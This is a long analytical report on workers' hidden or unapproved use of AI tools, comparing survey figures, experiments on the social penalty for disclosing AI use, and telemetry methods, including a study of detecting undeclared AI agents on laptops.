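Two-thirds of AI users said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. This is limited evidence of a review gap, because the question covers trivial cases, such as accepting a chatbot's synonym for "important", as well as serious ones, such as forwarding an unchecked summary of a contract. The question also doesn't cover whether any rule required a check. The 56% who said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI are stronger evidence, since their answers indicate that at least some of the unchecked output was wrong and had consequences.

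Gillespie and colleagues also asked how often people take steps such as verifying AI output and considering the tool's limitations. On average across these steps, about half said they took them most of the time or always. This is compatible with the two-thirds figure, because someone who usually checks can still have skipped a check.

Among AI users, breaking policy and uploading sensitive material were most common where the organisation had banned generative AI (67%), and less common where a policy guided its use (56%) or there was no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. They may be, but this comparison is a poor test because only people who use AI answered these questions, which excludes employees who obeyed a ban by not using AI at all. Of the workers who never used AI, 14% gave as a reason that it was not approved or allowed. The figure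 for organisations without a policy is also lower partly because their employees had no AI policy to break. And an employer may have banned AI because staff were already uploading material they shouldn't.

A similar difficulty affects the finding that workers with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). Gillespie and colleagues think that trained people may trust AI too much, or feel entitled to decide for themselves how to use it. Training may also teach people the rules, so that they recognise a breach when a questionnaire asks about one. Among all AI users, 56% said they had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

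The survey was anonymous, but its designers warn that people may still have under-reported, because respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. The results seem to support this warning, since 63% had seen or heard of inappropriate use by other people, while 47% admitted to use of their own that could be considered inappropriate. The difference doesn't prove that people hid their own use, because a whole office can hear about one careless colleague.

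### British surveys, from one in ten to seven in ten

More recent figures come mostly from Britain. Deloitte, another consultancy, questioned 25,000 UK workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026 and plans to repeat the survey every six months, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that 63% of them had used AI tools at work. Almost one in ten workers had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of.

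In the same survey, 31% said they used generative AI without their employer's knowledge, three times the one in ten (Woollacott 2026, *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*). That is 31% of generative AI users, according to TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour*. Users were 63% of the sample, so the 31% comes to about 20% of all workers. This is still double the one in ten, because the two questions cover different things. Many employers would not mind a tool they have never heard about. Someone might also use the company's approved assistant for a task their manager doesn't know about, which would count as use without the employer's knowledge.

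Woollacott adds that 46% used free tools. If the 46% and the 31% are shares of the same group, at least 15% of that group used free tools that their employer knew about. This is a good reason not to read the Melbourne figure of 70% as a measure of shadow AI.

Microsoft's figure is far higher. Its *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of the UK employees surveyed had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% still did so every week. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees for Microsoft in October 2025, according to Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions*.

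The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Microsoft found that 71% of respondents used *unapproved* AI, while Deloitte found seven months later that only 63% used generative AI of *any* kind. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on a random sample of 2,003 is about two percentage points. Either many of Microsoft's respondents counted consumer tools that Deloitte's did not, or the two companies surveyed different kinds of workers.

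*Intentionally hide using AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article from June, reports that about two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools. The article is tagged PagerDuty, a software company that presumably sponsored the survey. The figure is difficult to believe if "banned" has its ordinary meaning. In the Melbourne study, only 6% of workers said their organisation banned generative AI, and another 34% said it had a policy guiding its use. Even if every such policy prohibited some tools, most workers would have had no banned tools to use. Bans could have spread in the following 18 months, and office workers are more likely than others to have a policy, but it seems likelier that "banned" includes tools nobody had approved.

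The table puts the main answers next to each other.

| Source | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal, on Deloitte | UK workers | Using a tool the employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Woollacott, on Deloitte | UK users of generative AI | Using it without the employer's knowledge | 31% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | AI users in 47 countries | Breaking policies or guidelines | 44% |
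| Microsoft | UK employees | Using unapproved consumer tools every week | 51% |
| Udinmwen | Office workers | Secretly using banned tools | About 66% |
| Microsoft | UK employees | Ever using unapproved consumer tools | 71% |

### Why the figures differ so much

The wording of the question probably matters most. Suppose an accountant's firm has no AI policy, and the accountant drafts letters with a free chatbot that nobody has approved or banned. The accountant would count in a survey about unapproved tools, but would count in a survey about tools the employer bans or would disapprove of only after guessing that the firm would object.

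Many people are in this position. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) reports that 60% of 2,900 full-time UK workers said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they didn't know whether it had any. In the Melbourne study, 41% said there was no policy on generative AI and 19% didn't know, also 60% in total. A question about approval can count all of these people as shadow AI users as soon as they open a chatbot, while a question about bans may count hardly any of them.

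Answers about policy also depend on how the question is worded. Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) contrasts 2024, when 90% of employees reported a lack of policies or guidance, with 2025, when 19% said their company had none. Irish employers may have introduced policies in that time, but workplaces rarely change so fast, and a change in the question seems a better explanation. The 65% in the title also depends on how the categories were defined. It covers people who use free external tools or pay for their own, and the remaining 35% are those whose employer pays. A worker with both a company licence and a free account would have to be counted in one group or the other, whereas respondents to the Melbourne survey could choose both.

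Survey percentages also depend on the denominator. The same number of people is always a higher percentage of AI users than of all workers, and news reports often drop the distinction. Surveying only office workers raises the percentage too, because it leaves out the cleaners, drivers and warehouse staff who have the least use for a chatbot. Both choices are valid. An employer with 500 office staff may well want the office figure, but a regulator who applied it to the whole workforce would overestimate the problem.

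The shares are lower when occasional use is excluded. Microsoft's 71% falls to 51% when only weekly use is counted, and in the Melbourne study the share who broke policies falls from 44% to 31% without those who answered "rarely". For an inventory, even a single use may matter, because a contract uploaded once has still left the company. The weekly figures are better for judging how much work goes through unapproved tools, though they don't measure how long people spend using them.

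### Who answers online questionnaires

How researchers find respondents may matter as much as what they ask. The Melbourne team used online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It matched each country's sample to the population by age, gender and region, with a few exceptions. This does not ensure that respondents spend a typical amount of time at a computer, and people who answer surveys online are probably more likely than average to have tried a chatbot. The report acknowledges that its samples in emerging economies contain too many university graduates, who use AI more.

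The European Working Conditions Survey used a different method, random sampling and face-to-face interviews, and found much lower use. It covered about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them interviewed in the first half of 2024. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed the data and found that 12% of workers said they used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In the Melbourne study, a few months later, 49% of Dutch workers and 50% of German workers used AI at least occasionally. Those were the lowest figures among the European countries for which it reports such figures, yet they are about twice the highest in Henseke's data.

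Rapid growth in use explains some of this difference, and the wording of the questions explains more. The European interviewers asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar programs as examples. The Melbourne question covered AI tools in general, and 45% of the AI users in that survey named voice assistants such as Siri among the tools they used for work. Someone who asks a phone to set a reminder for a meeting could therefore count as an AI user in the Melbourne survey but not in the European one. The interviewers' presence may also have discouraged a few people from mentioning AI.

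The Melbourne team found that 66% of American workers used AI at work at least occasionally around the start of 2025. Henseke cites a survey by the economist Bick and colleagues in which the share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% by early 2026.

Surveys of the same country in the same winter can differ by 40 percentage points on how many people use AI at all, so they can't be expected to agree on how many use it against the rules. This casts doubt on every estimate of shadow AI.

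### Sponsors and reluctance

Most of these surveys have a commercial sponsor. Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers, and a finding that staff use consumer tools without their employer's knowledge gives employers a reason to buy an approved one. Deloitte and KPMG sell advice on how to manage AI. A sponsor can get a striking number without inventing anything, by asking about "unapproved" tools instead of banned ones and putting the "ever" figure in the headline. The Melbourne study is the easiest of these surveys to check because its report includes its question wording, the spread of answers and the make-up of its samples, but it still took some arithmetic to find out what its 57% meant.

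The sponsor's interest favours higher figures, but workers have reason to keep quiet about rule-breaking, so any single question probably misses some of it. Even so, the true figure may not be above the highest one in the table, because an online panel may contain too many AI users, and that error could be larger than the under-reporting. Deloitte's one in ten may well be too low for the behaviour it describes, while Microsoft's 71% is probably too high for UK workers as a whole.

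### What firms report

Surveys of employers often give much lower figures for AI use than surveys of workers. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November 2026, that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. The difference between these figures doesn't measure how many employees use AI without their firm's knowledge, because the first is a percentage of firms and the second a percentage of people.

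Suppose a town has ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use the official assistant. Then 10% of the town's firms and about 46% of its workers use AI, a gap of about 36 percentage points without any shadow AI.

The share of firms that report using AI can also equal the share of workers who use it even when firms have declared none of their workers' use. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. The first reports that it uses AI because a program reads its invoices overnight, but none of its staff use the program. The second reports that it uses no AI, although all its employees use a chatbot on their phones. Both shares are 50%, so the difference is zero.

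Firm size matters because most firms are small and large ones employ a disproportionate share of the workforce. In the Melbourne team's survey, 70% of American workers said their organisation used AI, at least to a small extent. That was around the turn of 2025, nearly two years before the Census Bureau's figure of a quarter of firms. Some of those workers may have been wrong about their employer. But 70% of workers could be right even if only a minority of firms use AI, provided those firms are large enough.

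Employers and workers also know different things, so each side overlooks AI use that the other might report. The person who fills in a firm's questionnaire can report only what head office knows about. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, points out that employers don't necessarily have evidence when staff use a personal ChatGPT account on their phones. Workers may not recognise AI that runs inside other software.

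When a survey asks managers directly whether anyone in their company uses unapproved AI, a single user makes "yes" the correct answer, even in a company of 500 people. Nine in ten managers could therefore correctly answer "yes" while only a small fraction of their staff used unapproved AI.

### When firms and workers agree

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises whether they use at least one AI technology. Henseke compared the share of firms that said yes with the share of workers who reported using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country, such as manufacturing in Denmark. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two shares rose together in a perfectly straight line.

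In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, excluding farming, mining and finance. A similar share of employees in comparable organisations, 13.8%, used it.

This correlation counts against the most dramatic claims about shadow AI in early 2024, because it would have been weaker if AI use had been widespread in industries whose firms reported none. Henseke used it to check that the survey question measured AI use sensibly, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence on whether firms know which of their employees use AI.

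One reason is that a correlation does not measure whether two levels match. If workers in every cell used AI at twice the rate that firms reported, the correlation would be 1. The close match between 13.8% and 13.5% is not conclusive either, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of firms, as in the town with ten employers. Eurostat's figure also includes AI that no employee notices, while the workers' answers cover only AI that they recognise. And workers and firms can agree across an industry but disagree inside each firm. Danish manufacturers as a group could report the right amount of AI while the workers who use it are mostly in factories that reported none.

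Henseke also found that, in jobs where generative AI could help, people were more likely to take it up if they had a degree, did more analytical work or had more say in decisions at their workplace. Working in a large organisation made no such difference. Henseke concludes that individual skills and job content shape the use of AI alongside the employer's policy.

Researchers have to question both an employer and its staff, then compare the answers firm by firm, to find out how much AI use the employer has missed. Henseke cites a German study, Arntz and colleagues (2026), that linked data on employers to data on their employees and found that workers often led the adoption of AI informally. Such data could at least show how many AI users work for firms that report having no AI, which can't be worked out from separate national percentages for employers and workers.

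## Why people do not disclose their AI use

Many workers who use AI avoid telling anyone, and experiments suggest they have reason to. People tend to think less of someone who used AI than of someone who did the same work without it, and they trust that person less. This effect seems to vanish where nearly everyone uses AI. Interviews also point to reasons that have little to do with shame. Often nobody asked, or the employer had not yet decided what it allowed.

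### How people judge someone who uses AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others did judge them that way. The findings come from four preregistered experiments (the plans were recorded in advance) with 4,439 participants. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Jessica Reif, a doctoral researcher at Duke University, began studying the subject after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use generative AI. They had no complaint about its output but worried about how using it would look.

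*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a research poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), shows that participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier than those who got it from another source, so the penalty was not simply for needing help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that colleagues are also less willing to help an employee who works with AI.

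*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed their AI use than in people who did not. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in these experiments fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using it.

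The loss of trust from disclosing AI use appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Exposure by a third party reduced trust even more, but this is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduced trust one and a half times as much as disclosure, for example, staying silent would still lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure were above two in three.

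In a follow-up study for *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and to read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. One group saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the other saw only a loading symbol. The first group trusted the director less, by 0.46 standard deviations (*d*). This measure compares the gap between the groups with the spread of individual scores, and 0.5 conventionally counts as medium. With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 0.9.

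Schilke and Reimann point out that their participants judged strangers after a first encounter, and that all the tasks concerned personnel. Using a chatbot for a dismissal letter is also unusually unsympathetic. A colleague of ten years who uses one to draft meeting notes may lose no trust.

They attribute the penalty to AI use looking unusual, which then makes the person seem less committed and less authentic, but they caution that their data cannot confirm the order of those steps. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. Evidence from medicine doesn't fit that prediction neatly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did. The effect was stronger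 among younger participants, who are presumably more used to AI.

### Where AI is already normal

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona), Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this loss of trust will fade. Two experiments with software engineers offer the best clue so far.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Engineers who believed that AI had helped rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

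*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 447 Microsoft engineers in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, randomly labeled as written with or without AI and by a junior or senior author. The table compares the results with those from the earlier research at a large Chinese technology company.

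| Who judged the code | Effect of the AI label on rated competence (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Chinese company, reviewers who had not adopted AI | −0.46 |
| Chinese company, all reviewers | −0.31 |
| Chinese company, reviewers who had adopted AI | −0.02 |
| Microsoft | −0.07 |

The Microsoft figure is indistinguishable from zero, and an experiment of that size would almost certainly have detected a penalty as large as the Chinese average. Nearly 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, compared with an adoption rate of 41% at the Chinese company. The engineers did rate the same code and its author more highly when the author was labeled as senior.

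There is reason for caution about the experiment because Butler and colleagues did not preregister it and most of them work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. They also did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the AI label. Some had, since reviewers mentioned AI in about 12% of their feedback on labeled code and 3% of their feedback on unlabeled code.

The result also conflicts with *The transparency dilemma*, which found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology. The results may differ because Microsoft's engineers were judging people who do the same job with the same tools, while many of Schilke and Reimann's participants were judging someone whose services they received. If so, an office could be relaxed about AI internally and still not disclose its use to customers.

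### When a bad opinion costs money

Most of these experiments measure opinions about imaginary people. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how real workers behave when someone can see them using AI. Posing as an employer on the freelance platform Upwork, Almog hired 450 Americans to sort blurred images into categories. After giving a first answer for each image, workers saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. A human resources specialist would later score the workers, and a better score improved their chance of a second job at double pay.

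The specialist saw only how many answers some workers got right. For other workers, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and was less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They switched less often even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time.

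In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own answer, *p*, is below the AI's, κ. A worker who expects a penalty for relying on AI, equivalent to λ in lost accuracy, switches only when *p* is below κ − λ. If κ is 85% and λ is 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer and gives up five points of expected accuracy to look independent.

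The workers' expectations were reasonable. Almog later asked some of them to score other workers, and paid them according to how well those people went on to perform. On average, they marked someone down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that these evaluators already knew how it felt to be judged for using AI.

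The AI tool in this experiment was official, so using it broke no rules. Almog also fixed the number of second jobs in advance to reduce any fear that using the AI would leave less work for people. The effect therefore comes mainly from workers' concern about how using AI would make them look.

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that some people will pay to punish AI users. They gave 491 British adults 40p each and the chance to spend it on destroying the £1 bonus of someone who had counted emojis in a grid, with or without a language model's help. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and the spender gained nothing. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had relied entirely on the model. That cost them only about 7p, and in games of this kind a few people destroy money for no reason, so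 the figure overstates their anger at AI. But they destroyed more of the bonus the more its owner had relied on the model.

In one experiment, participants saw either how often someone had actually used an AI model to count emojis or how often that person said they had. They punished people who said they had not used it more harshly than people who really had not, presumably because they suspected a lie. Among heavy users, however, they punished those who admitted their use less than those whose actual use was shown. Effort is the whole point of counting emojis, so using AI for it looks more like cheating than it would for most office work.

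### What workers say about it

Experiments with strangers cannot show what people do in their own offices. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, a team led from University College London, interviewed 19 people between December 2024 and January 2025. The interviewees had jobs in fields such as law, accounting, software and marketing, and all used generative AI for work at least weekly.

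A trainee solicitor who used Lexis+ AI, a product made for lawyers, said that older colleagues looked down on generative AI, so it was "best not to agitate them". A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't mention it. "She thought I was a genius," he said. A cybersecurity engineer used AI every day but would not admit it while the employer's policies were still in draft, and thought everyone else was keeping quiet for the same reason.

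Xia and colleagues distinguish *concealment*, removing traces of AI to avoid other people's disapproval, from *critique*, removing them because the output isn't good enough. One lecturer took the list of words that his university treats as signs of AI in students' essays, such as "delves", and kept them out of his own writing so that it would sound like him. Several interviewees were proud of their skill at removing these traces and saw it as proof of expertise. A manager who reads the finished document sees no sign of AI, whichever motive the writer had.

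Others were not hiding their AI use but saw no reason to mention it. A software engineer said that people at his workplace cared only about results: "However you did it, nobody cares." Another said that asking AI for help was like pressing a key on the keyboard, which nobody reports to a colleague.

The 19 participants volunteered through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Xia and colleagues left out anyone whose employer banned generative AI, because a ban would have limited how they could learn to use it. That made sense for a study of learning, but it excluded the people with the most reason to hide their AI use.

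Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers thought clients could usually spot AI from the work, so they took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less sure they could spot it, and they wanted freelancers to raise the matter first.

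Disclosure also depends on the audience. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. One lecturer faced the opposite pressure and would not share a failed experiment with colleagues who loved AI and would hear nothing against it. Willingness to disclose had little to do with pride in the work. One respondent said, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

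### What a change of policy would alter

Of the motives for not disclosing AI use, fear of looking lazy or incompetent has the strongest evidence, because it comes from experiments as well as interviews. An employer's approval of a tool removes the risk of discipline but does not change what colleagues think of the people who use it. Workers in Almog's study used an official tool and still held back. Mandatory disclosure does not remove the penalty for disclosing either, according to Schilke and Reimann, who warn that without enforcement the penalty falls on those who comply. If the experience of Microsoft's engineers applies to other workplaces, widespread use may reduce the penalty more than any rule.

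Some employees may hide their AI use because they fear being replaced, though the evidence for this is indirect. The economists Cullen, Li and Li showed half of 971 participants a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41% of that half then refused a $10 bonus for their past answers, compared with 25% of the others. The experiment was about withholding data, but a similar worry could discourage an employee from declaring that AI now writes the weekly report. A clearer AI policy wouldn't ease that worry, but a promise about jobs might if staff believed it.

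**Unclear rules.** A clear policy would help the cybersecurity engineer, who was waiting for one, but it would help less with people who think they already follow the rules. Hwang and colleagues showed clients' written policies to another 100 freelancers, who often misread what the policies allowed. Misreadings were worst where a client allowed AI for "minor" tasks, because freelancers and clients disagreed about which tasks were minor. Freelancers considered drafting emails minor, for example, while clients thought it depended on the recipient. Freelancers were also more willing to disclose AI use when a policy encouraged it, while clients more often demanded disclosure when their policy discouraged or banned it.

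Much of the non-disclosure described in the interviews came from indifference or habit, and nobody had asked about AI use. This may be the easiest kind to change, since someone only has to ask. The question would have to name ordinary tasks, though, because people who think of AI as a tool like a keyboard will not list it when a form asks for "AI systems".

**Keeping the gains.** An employee who uses AI to finish a six-hour job in two may prefer not to mention it. This motive is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. The closest example is the man whose colleague thought him a genius, but he gained credit rather than free time. If the motive is common, approving more tools would not address it, because the employee is worried about what the manager would do with the four hours saved.

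### Are poor official tools the main cause?

A popular explanation for shadow AI is that the official tools are bad or arrive too late, so staff find their own. This explanation suits companies that sell official tools, such as Microsoft, whose British survey the previous section discussed. But *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) also lists gaps in what the available tools can do among the usual causes, along with pressure to be productive and unclear guidance.

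Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 communications, energy and water companies between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the companies described shadow AI as common, while the other company had blocked unapproved tools early. At the 26, staff had begun using public chatbots before their employer offered anything, which supports the idea that slow approval is partly to blame. But they continued after the official tools arrived, which slow approval can't explain, though the poor quality of those tools might. The interviewees were managers describing other people's behaviour, so their accounts are stronger evidence that shadow AI exists than of why staff use it.

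The Chinese technology company, by contrast, made its official tool easy to get. Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) reports that the company installed an AI coding assistant on every work computer, built it into normal workflows and promoted it. Yet records for 28,698 engineers during 2024 showed low and uneven use. Female engineers told the researchers that they had no objection to the tool and that it made them more productive, but they still did not use it, according to HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*. The records cover only the official assistant, so they don't show whether these engineers used other AI tools privately.

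None of these studies isolates the quality of the official tool as a cause. To do that, an employer could give a better assistant to randomly chosen departments, leave the rules unchanged for everyone, and record the use of approved and unapproved tools in both groups. Comparing use before and after a launch would not be enough, because a company that launches an assistant also announces that AI is acceptable, which alone could change what people do.

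Poor approved tools probably explain part of why people use unapproved chatbots, but they explain much less well why people don't disclose that use. Freelancers have no approved tool to be dissatisfied with, and most of them still wait for the client to ask before disclosing AI use.

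## What computer logs and device scans show

Computers automatically record much of what people do with them. These records, called telemetry, include network traffic, browser activity, laptop scans and software usage logs. Telemetry can reveal AI use that surveys and inventories miss, because a network log may show that an employee used a chatbot even if they would never tell their manager.

Telemetry also misses a lot because each kind of record covers only some devices and programs. Companies that sell monitoring software publish most of the figures. Telemetry works best for finding out whether a known service or program is in use on a work computer. It is much less useful for measuring an organisation's total AI use or finding out what people use AI for.

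### What each kind of record covers

When an employee opens a chatbot at the office, the laptop looks up the service's internet address and opens an encrypted connection to it. Many companies pass this traffic through a gateway, which logs the service each device contacted, the time and the amount of data. Software then compares the service names with a catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, lists more than 31,000 cloud applications, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). The software cannot discover an application missing from the catalogue.

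A network log shows that a laptop contacted an AI company but not which program made the contact, so an approved application and an unapproved script can look identical. If a model runs on the laptop itself, the log doesn't record its use because no traffic leaves the machine. The log also misses laptops on home networks, unless company software routes their traffic through the gateway, and personal phones on mobile data. A standard published in March 2026 lets a browser encrypt the name of the service it contacts, although the IP address may still reveal it.

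Some employers use a security extension inside the browser instead. An extension works on the page before encryption, so it can record the site, the account the employee signed in with and the text they paste. It keeps working when the employee takes the laptop home. But it covers only the browsers where the employer has installed it, so it misses desktop applications and agents that run from a command line.

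Device scans list the programs on a laptop, and some also check what is running. An ordinary software inventory relies on installation records, so it includes a desktop chatbot that nobody has opened for months but leaves out a script that calls a model every morning. Microsoft's security software now looks for AI agents as they run, according to Canale and Soulis, but only for products on its list. Scans can find models that run locally, but they cannot reach a phone or home computer that the company does not manage.

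The usage logs of approved products are the most precise records. They typically show each request's sender, time, model and length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. They don't cover other products, and they often leave out the text of the request. Without the text, the entries for a recruiter using the AI marketing assistant to rank job applicants look much like those for a colleague using it to draft slogans.

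AI features inside ordinary software are hard to detect with any of these methods. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports that roughly 95% of users use applications with AI features. A gateway would log a connection to the supplier of the spreadsheet or customer database, just as it did before the supplier added AI.

The table shows which records would usually reveal some common kinds of use.

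| AI use | Network traffic | Browser extension | Device scan | Approved product's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in a browser, at the office | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Public chatbot on a work laptop at home | Only through a company gateway | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Public chatbot on a personal phone, using mobile data | No | No | No | No |
| Model running on a work laptop | No | No | Often | No |
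| AI feature in ordinary software | Connection only | Sometimes | Program only | Only if the supplier logs the feature |
| Approved assistant, unapproved task | Connection only | Sometimes | Program only | The use but not the task |

### Personal and company accounts

Many of the published figures concern whether employees use company or personal accounts. When an employee signs in to ChatGPT with a personal account instead of a company one, the employer's contract and settings do not apply, and the employer may have no record of the conversation.

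Netskope sells software that monitors cloud traffic, and its *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) draws on data from October 2024 to October 2025. According to TechCentral.ie, 47% of the generative AI users in that data used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* adds that the 47% includes people who also used a company account.

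Netskope's European figures, reported by Help Net Security, show that the share of users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, while the share on company-managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%. The share who switched between both rose from 7% to 15%. At each date, the personal and company shares minus the overlap come to exactly 100%, so the share who used only one kind can be calculated.

| Accounts that European AI users had | Start of period | End of period |
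|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 72% | 28% |
| Company only | 21% | 57% |
| Both | 7% | 15% |

Companies appear to have moved most of their AI users to official accounts. People who use both official and personal accounts are harder to explain, because they already have an approved tool. Their share doubled, which fits the Australian managers' reports of staff who kept using public chatbots after official tools became available.

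The fall in personal accounts may look steeper than it was. Anyone who switched to a phone after being blocked dropped out of the data, and new users who started on a company account lowered the percentage without anyone giving up a personal one. Netskope's customers pay for monitoring, so they probably manage AI more closely than most employers.

Akamai, another security company, reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts (*Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*, summarised in Gomez, 2026, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*). This does not confirm Netskope's 47%, because Netskope counts users and Akamai counts conversations. If nine employees in an office of ten use company accounts, and the tenth holds half of all the conversations on a personal one, the figure is 10% by users and 50% by conversations. Akamai also has a commercial interest in the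 subject, because it bought LayerX, a firm that monitors AI use in browsers.

Neither company's figure measures unapproved use, since an employer without an official tool may be happy for staff to use free accounts.

Netskope also counts the times staff send sensitive data to AI applications. ITPro reports 223 such incidents a month for the average organisation and 2,100 for the top quarter. The "average" is presumably the median, because if each organisation in the top quarter had 2,100 incidents, the overall mean would be at least 525. A few customers account for most of the incidents, and a customer with strict rules will record more of them than one with the same staff and lax rules.

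### Why an agent looks like ordinary software

An agent is harder to detect than a chatbot in a browser tab. It runs on the laptop with the employee's permissions, opens files and carries out commands, and it may be a homemade script with no product name. Canale and Soulis studied whether a company could find undeclared agents on Windows laptops.

Antivirus software often identifies unknown programs by their behaviour, but an AI agent behaves much like some ordinary software. The agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and, between messages, runs commands through a shell, a program that carries out typed instructions. When a developer installs a package of code with npm, a common installer, npm also downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run scripts through a shell. An administrator's automation script does much the same.

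Canale and Soulis describe any running program *p* by its behaviour, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour covers the programs that *p* starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity covers the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are *behavioural twins* if they have the same behaviour but different identities.

An AI agent might contact an AI company every five seconds and pass commands to a shell. An ordinary automation script might behave the same way but contact a public index of software packages instead. A detector that uses only behaviour, and not the address contacted, must classify both programs alike, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

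Canale and Soulis rightly call the statement trivial, but it means that tuning such a detector cannot separate the twins. They also note that the statement is limited, because real agents may differ from other software in finer ways, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. A detector that measured those differences might do better, but they did not test one.

Their own program, Agent Detector, looks at identity first and behaviour second:

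1. It lists the running programs and their open connections, which Windows stores as numerical addresses.
2. It matches the addresses to service names. For this it uses the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps the names it has looked up, or the address ranges that a few providers publish as their own.
3. It compares the names with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services.
4. It checks whether a program connected to an AI service has also started a shell.
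5. It looks for installed AI tools, their settings and signs of recent use.

If the program finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice they must acknowledge. It does not read prompts or block anything.

### The test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tried the detector on 24 small test cases, all on one Windows laptop. Twelve were synthetic agents. Most of these kept a connection to a real AI service and sent a harmless command to a shell every few seconds. They used an invalid access key, so the services refused every request and no model replied.

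Three cases were AI components that are not agents on their own, such as a program that contacts a model but has no tools to act with. The other nine were harmless: three programs that closely matched the agents' behaviour, five ordinary developer jobs such as installing packages, and one program that had inherited a setting for an AI service it did not use.

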